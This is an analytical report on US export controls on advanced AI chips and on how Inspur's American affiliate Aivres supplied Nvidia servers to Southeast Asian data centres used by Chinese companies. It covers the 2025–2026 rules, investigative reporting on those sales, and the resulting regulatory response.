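The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. This would have ended the practice of treating subsidiaries separately from their listed parents. Had the rule been in force in 2023, it would not have covered Inspur Electronic Information, because Inspur Group owns only about 32% of it. Within Inspur, the rule would mainly affect companies in which the server maker or another listed Inspur company holds a majority.

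The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) stayed it from 10 November 2025. A year later, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the stay to 10 January 2027, but BIS gave no reason for the extension. If BIS lets the stay expire, unlisted majority-owned subsidiaries abroad will immediately lose their separate status.

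In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed one of the controls and began to consider applications to send China chips of the H200's class case by case, subject to conditions. This probably helps Inspur's customers more than Inspur, because the new policy covers chips for China as a country, and Inspur Electronic Information faces a separate policy of denial under the Entity List. A Chinese cloud company might get a licence for H200s, but would have trouble using it if Inspur were to build the servers.

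### Remote access

None of these rules covered Chinese companies that rented chips instead of buying them. According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. A Malaysian data centre could import Nvidia chips and rent all of them to a company in Beijing.

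The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS considers these applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on a social network.

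"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

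The limit of 12 million TPP is small compared with the largest data centres, but it is enough to train a large language model. The 2,128 GPUs that trained Yuan 1.0 were probably A100s, which would give them a combined TPP of about 10.6 million, just under the limit. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750 petaflop/s. If the chips ran at 40% of that, the roughly 10,500 petaflop/s-days used to train Yuan3.0 Ultra would take 35 days. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power to train a model like Inspur's largest, but not enough for the much larger training runs of the leading laboratories.

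Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share work over a network, so operators can't get around the threshold by dividing chips between them. The rule also covers a data centre that imports chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, because the change of use counts as a transfer. Centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

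A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) describes these reports as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

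The rule affects Inspur indirectly. Its published summary does not mention the company, and a server maker is not an obvious target for limits on renting. But data centres that serve Chinese tenants will buy fewer AI servers with American chips if they cannot get licences. Some of those tenants may then turn to machines in China, where Inspur is a large seller.

### Arguments over the November 2026 rule

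The case for the rule is that the older controls made little sense without it, because a company that trains a model on rented chips gets the same model as one that owns its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. The rule's text gives weapons development and cyber-espionage as examples of what rented computing power could support. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) likewise describes the rule as closing a loophole, and cites Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

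Industry lawyers object more to the rule's design than to its aim. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as points companies could contest before public comments close on 19 January 2027. It also calls BIS's claims about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule "contestable". That objection is reasonable, since those operators could rely on the published positions of 2009 and 2014, though the firm also has clients with money at stake. A more basic difficulty is that an operator has to work out who ultimately owns each tenant, and then whether the tenant is really running an exempt recommender system.

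The rule's drafting was also unusual, because BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text that it did not draft, though this is not an argument against the rule's contents.

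The five added countries bear much of the burden. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore's government was discussing the details with US authorities. The government said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

China objected on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. Beijing had condemned the March 2025 listings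 in similar terms.

The complaint about jurisdiction accurately describes the rule, which can require a US licence when a Malaysian company rents computing power to a Chinese one. But in their November statements, the ministries addressed American authority and fairness to Chinese industry. They did not discuss Inspur or offer evidence against the claim that it helped build military supercomputers.

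China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States persists. The US government has reason to take the threat seriously, because it suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 as part of a truce in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths.

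## Trade records and reporting on Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate

Aivres is a California company that builds AI servers and sells many of them to data centres in Southeast Asia. Because it is American, it can buy Nvidia's newest chips, which US rules keep from Inspur Electronic Information in China. If Inspur still has a way to profit from those chips or help Chinese companies use them, it is probably through Aivres. Most public information about Aivres comes from a lawsuit, customs data and newspaper investigations.

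### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

Aivres operated as Inspur Systems until 2023. Some of the best evidence about its origins comes from a patent lawsuit that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American rival, filed against several Inspur companies in April 2024. A March 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company v. Inspur Group Co., Ltd* describes screenshots of Inspur Group's website from 2023. They list Inspur Systems, in Milpitas, California, as the group's "US Main Office".

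HPE alleged that Inspur Group renamed its American affiliate Aivres after the March 2023 listing and took the Inspur brand off the affiliate's office and servers. A summary of the complaint, Ex Parte's *Hewlett Packard Enterprises Co v. Inspur Group Co Ltd*, dates the new name to 1 May 2023. HPE also alleged that Inspur Electronic Information indirectly owned all of both Aivres and Kaytus, a server company in Singapore. Aivres and Kaytus sold the same machine under different model names, according to the complaint as reported in DCD's *HPE files lawsuit against Inspur alleging patent infringement and deceptive business practices*.

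Inspur Group denied controlling Aivres. Its deputy manager declared that the group had no offices or employees in the United States and no say over the other companies' business, but did not dispute the website listing. The judge considered the facts contested and allowed HPE to seek more evidence. Within weeks the parties reached a deal in principle and the judge closed the case, according to Law360's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company v. Inspur Group Co., Ltd. et al* (2025). The court therefore never decided who controls Aivres.

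Inspur Electronic Information's filings suggest a change at about the same time. Its interim report of August 2023 lists Aivres Systems as a wholly owned American unit, Asia Times reported in September 2026. Its 2023 annual report, published in April 2024, mentions neither Aivres nor any US operations. A sale, a transfer to another Inspur company or a decision to disclose less could each explain the omission. A Chinese financial columnist quoted by Asia Times says Aivres became a sister company of Inspur Electronic Information. Others claim the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now owns Aivres, but cite no official announcement.

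The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held a stake of about one third, but accounts of the story disagree about which company the stake is in. Asia Times says it is in Aivres itself, while PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says it is in Aivres's parent company.

The second version happens to match Inspur Group's stake of about 32% in Inspur Electronic Information. If Inspur Electronic Information is the unnamed parent, Aivres could still be wholly owned by a company on the Entity List, and "one third" would badly understate the connection. This is only a guess, and Aivres no longer appears in the 2023 annual report, which is evidence against it.

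Many accounts still call Aivres an Inspur subsidiary, a term that normally implies majority ownership or control. "Affiliate" is safer because it fits both versions of Inspur's stake.

### Three investigations

The Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Each rack contains 72 Blackwell chips, so Indosat got 2,304 chips for about $43,000 each, including the rest of the rack hardware.

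Aivres also helped find the customer who would use them, according to the Journal's sources, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. Fudan representatives reportedly attended the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. Indosat then bought the racks and had them running or ready to run in Jakarta by October 2025.

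INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers go through the same regulation. Nvidia said that its compliance team clears partners before they receive its products. Aivres did not respond.

In March 2026 the Journal described a much larger plan. According to Tanna and Christy's summary for Reuters, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain about 36,000 chips and probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aivres was to supply them and Aolani was to own and run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

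The plan was about 25 times the size of Aolani's existing business, which then had about $100 million worth of hardware. It is unclear who was funding the expansion. Aolani had been renting older Nvidia H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani said that it follows all export rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Nvidia said the rules let companies build clouds outside restricted countries "by design". ByteDance did not immediately answer Reuters. The story describes the companies' plans in March and does not establish how many of the machines Aolani eventually received.

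In September 2026, The New York Times published a broader investigation based on company documents, supply contracts, thousands of shipping records and visits to sites in China, Southeast Asia and California. The reporters found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a summary in a Taiwanese newspaper, 自由時報's *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026). More than $3 billion of this was for computers with Blackwell chips and similar equipment. At the prices per chip implied by the Jakarta and Malaysia deals, $3 billion would buy between 43,000 and 69,000 chips.

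Some of the buyers rent computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance. One large customer was Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, 2025) had already reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received nearly $2 billion of Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly from Aivres. Those shipments fall within the period covered by the $5.6 billion, so the two totals should not be added together.

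Inspur, Aivres, Alibaba and ByteDance did not reply to the newspaper's questions for the September story. An Nvidia spokesman said the company does not support diversion of its products and works with well-known partners to make sure sales comply with US rules.

### Chips used from China and chips sent to China

In the Jakarta and Malaysia deals, the chips stay in Southeast Asia and engineers at a Chinese company use them over a network. Several accounts wrongly say the hardware went to China. PC Gamer says the Jakarta racks were "delivered to Chinese shores", and Asia Times describes the same Journal report as showing that servers were diverted into China. Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) presents the entire $5.6 billion as technology sent to China.

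Remote use was lawful when these deals took place, but sending Blackwell chips to China without a licence was illegal. Remote use is also easier to stop, because a data centre in Jakarta can cut off a tenant if the rules change. Once a chip is in China, its owner can resell it or move it to a military laboratory, and US officials can do little about it.

The New York Times did find servers entering China through a different company, a Chinese firm called Maginfra, which imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia in six months. More than 1,500 of them had prices typical of high-end AI machines. Maginfra has no direct connection to Inspur on paper, but it has state ownership in its background, its address is near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents used to work for Inspur. The newspaper also reported that Chinese universities, some of them involved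 in defence research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. In November 2025 Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing to part of a Chinese state bank.

William George, head of research at the trade data company ImportGenius, said it was hard not to see signs of a state-backed network for evading export controls. Maginfra did not reply to the newspaper. The address and former employees are circumstantial evidence, and a high price suggests but does not prove which chips are in a server. The university purchases are more direct evidence because they involve Inspur by name. 自由時報 treats Maginfra as a separate supply chain and does not trace its servers back to Aivres.

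C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that analyses trade and company records, traced 50 smuggled shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.2% of Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia in the Times investigation. The $13.4 million is a minimum, because smugglers have an incentive to keep shipments out of the records or misdescribe them.

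### What shipping records can establish

A trade record published by The New York Times in 2025 shows that Aivres sent servers worth $25.4 million to Speedmatrix by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur on 27 June 2024. The description gives a KAYTUS model number and refers to Nvidia's H800. Aivres was therefore exporting servers under the brand of KAYTUS, the Singapore company that HPE had called Aivres's sister company. This is firmer evidence of a link between the two than the complaint alone.

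A record like this is good evidence of who sold what to whom, when, and at what declared price, provided the importer described the goods honestly. It doesn't show who will use the machines, where the buyer's money came from, or whether the machines were later shipped on elsewhere. Reporters who went to the address given for Speedmatrix found a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign.

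Inspections have limits too. A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. People familiar with the visit said officials were concerned to find Nvidia equipment still in boxes, because some companies keep goods to show inspectors and ship them elsewhere afterwards. A year later, US officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. Nvidia said its own staff had visited several times and found no sign of diversion, and Megaspeed said it complied with all relevant laws.

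It would take a record of the second shipment, or a serial number found in China, to prove that a particular server went there, and a contract, or someone who knows its terms, to prove remote use. The Journal's two stories rely heavily on people familiar with the deals, so they add information that customs data cannot provide.

### Testing the Jakarta sale against the rules

Lawyers told the Journal that the Indosat arrangement complied with US rules. Nvidia's sale of the chips to Aivres was domestic, so the only sale tested in the table is Aivres's sale of the finished racks to Indosat. The test assumes that the Journal's account is accurate and that the parties were who they appeared to be.

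| Rule | Would the sale need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Inspur Group (March 2023) | No | Inspur Group was not a known party to the sale |
| Entries for six Inspur subsidiaries (March 2025) | No | Aivres is not one of the six |
| Limits on advanced chips for China (2022 and 2023) | No | The racks went to Indonesia |
| Headquarters rule (November 2023) | No | Indosat, an Indonesian company, received the chips |
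| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Probably | But the Trump administration did not enforce it |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | No | The rule covers foreign companies, and Aivres is American |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | Yes | Indonesia needs a licence, and INF Tech's share is over the limit |

The first two answers depend on Inspur's role. For instance, Aivres would have needed a licence if it had known that a listed Inspur company was an intermediary in the deal. None of the reporting on the Jakarta sale describes such a role, and common ownership alone would not trigger the licence requirement.

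The headquarters rule came closest to applying. If INF Tech had bought the same racks and paid Indosat to house them, Aivres would have needed a licence, because INF Tech has its headquarters in Shanghai. The chips, the building and the user would have been the same. Critics understandably call this a loophole, though Nvidia is right that the rules then in force allowed it.

Tom's Hardware says that the AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented the sale. A former Commerce Department official told the Journal that the rule would have given the government a chance to examine the customers. The official's more modest claim seems more accurate, since the government could have approved a licence.

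The Affiliates Rule was briefly in force in October 2025, when Indosat had the racks installed. The rule applied only to foreign companies, so it would not have covered Aivres, a California company, even with a 100% stake. Asia Times notes that a 33% stake would also be below the rule's 50% threshold.

The November 2026 rule would have required a licence for two separate reasons. Indonesia is one of its five high-risk countries, and the exemption for American-owned recipients would not help Indosat. INF Tech's share of the computing power is also far above the threshold of 12 million TPP. By Nvidia's specifications, each Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack does about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the US measure excludes those.) So the sums are:

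- TPP per chip: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300
- TPP of the Jakarta racks: 2,304 × 40,000 ≈ 92 million, or 7.7 times the threshold
- TPP of the planned ByteDance cluster: 36,000 × 40,000 = 1.44 billion, or 120 times the threshold

Four GB200 racks would stay just under the limit, and a fifth would exceed it. If Aivres itself had found INF Tech for Indosat, it could hardly have claimed not to know who would use the chips. BIS might still have approved the sale. If INF Tech is still using most of the Jakarta racks, the February 2027 deadline for existing data centres applies to Indosat.

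### The response

Washington has focused more on Megaspeed than on its supplier, Aivres. In October 2025, days after the first New York Times investigation, Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed. He mentioned chips passing through "a subsidiary of Inspur" but did not name Aivres (Cotton 2025). According to 自由時報's summary of the second investigation, federal officials had begun looking into Aivres's own business by September 2026, though it was unclear how far they had got.

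Nvidia kept working with Aivres in the meantime. It had listed the company as an "elite" partner, and in May 2026 it named Aivres as one of more than 20 companies starting full production of servers based on Nvidia's next-generation technology.

In November 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) said that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, and that the Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China. A day later, in a second letter, the senior minority members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and the House Ways and Means Committee cited reports that the Commerce Department had suspended its own investigation of Megaspeed after hearing from Nvidia. Both letters told officials to preserve their records.

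On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Three are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, and BIS will review licence applications for them under a presumption of denial, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). BIS cited a significant risk that advanced computing products would reach unauthorised customers. The listing largely prevents Aivres from selling to a customer that had bought more than a billion dollars' worth of its servers.

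Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its GPUs to four Southeast Asian countries. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. CNBC found an unusually large number of Nvidia chips for sale after the remote access rule came out, including thousands of the newer B300 model. Their owners had apparently intended them for data centres with Chinese tenants.

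Aivres does not appear to be on the Entity List. Deutscher, writing on 26 November 2026, calls it a subsidiary of Inspur and says only that Inspur is listed. Listing Aivres might also have less effect than expected, because it buys from Nvidia within the United States. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a named company from taking part in exports of American goods. Even without such an order, Aivres now needs a licence for most of the Southeast Asian trade that the newspapers uncovered.
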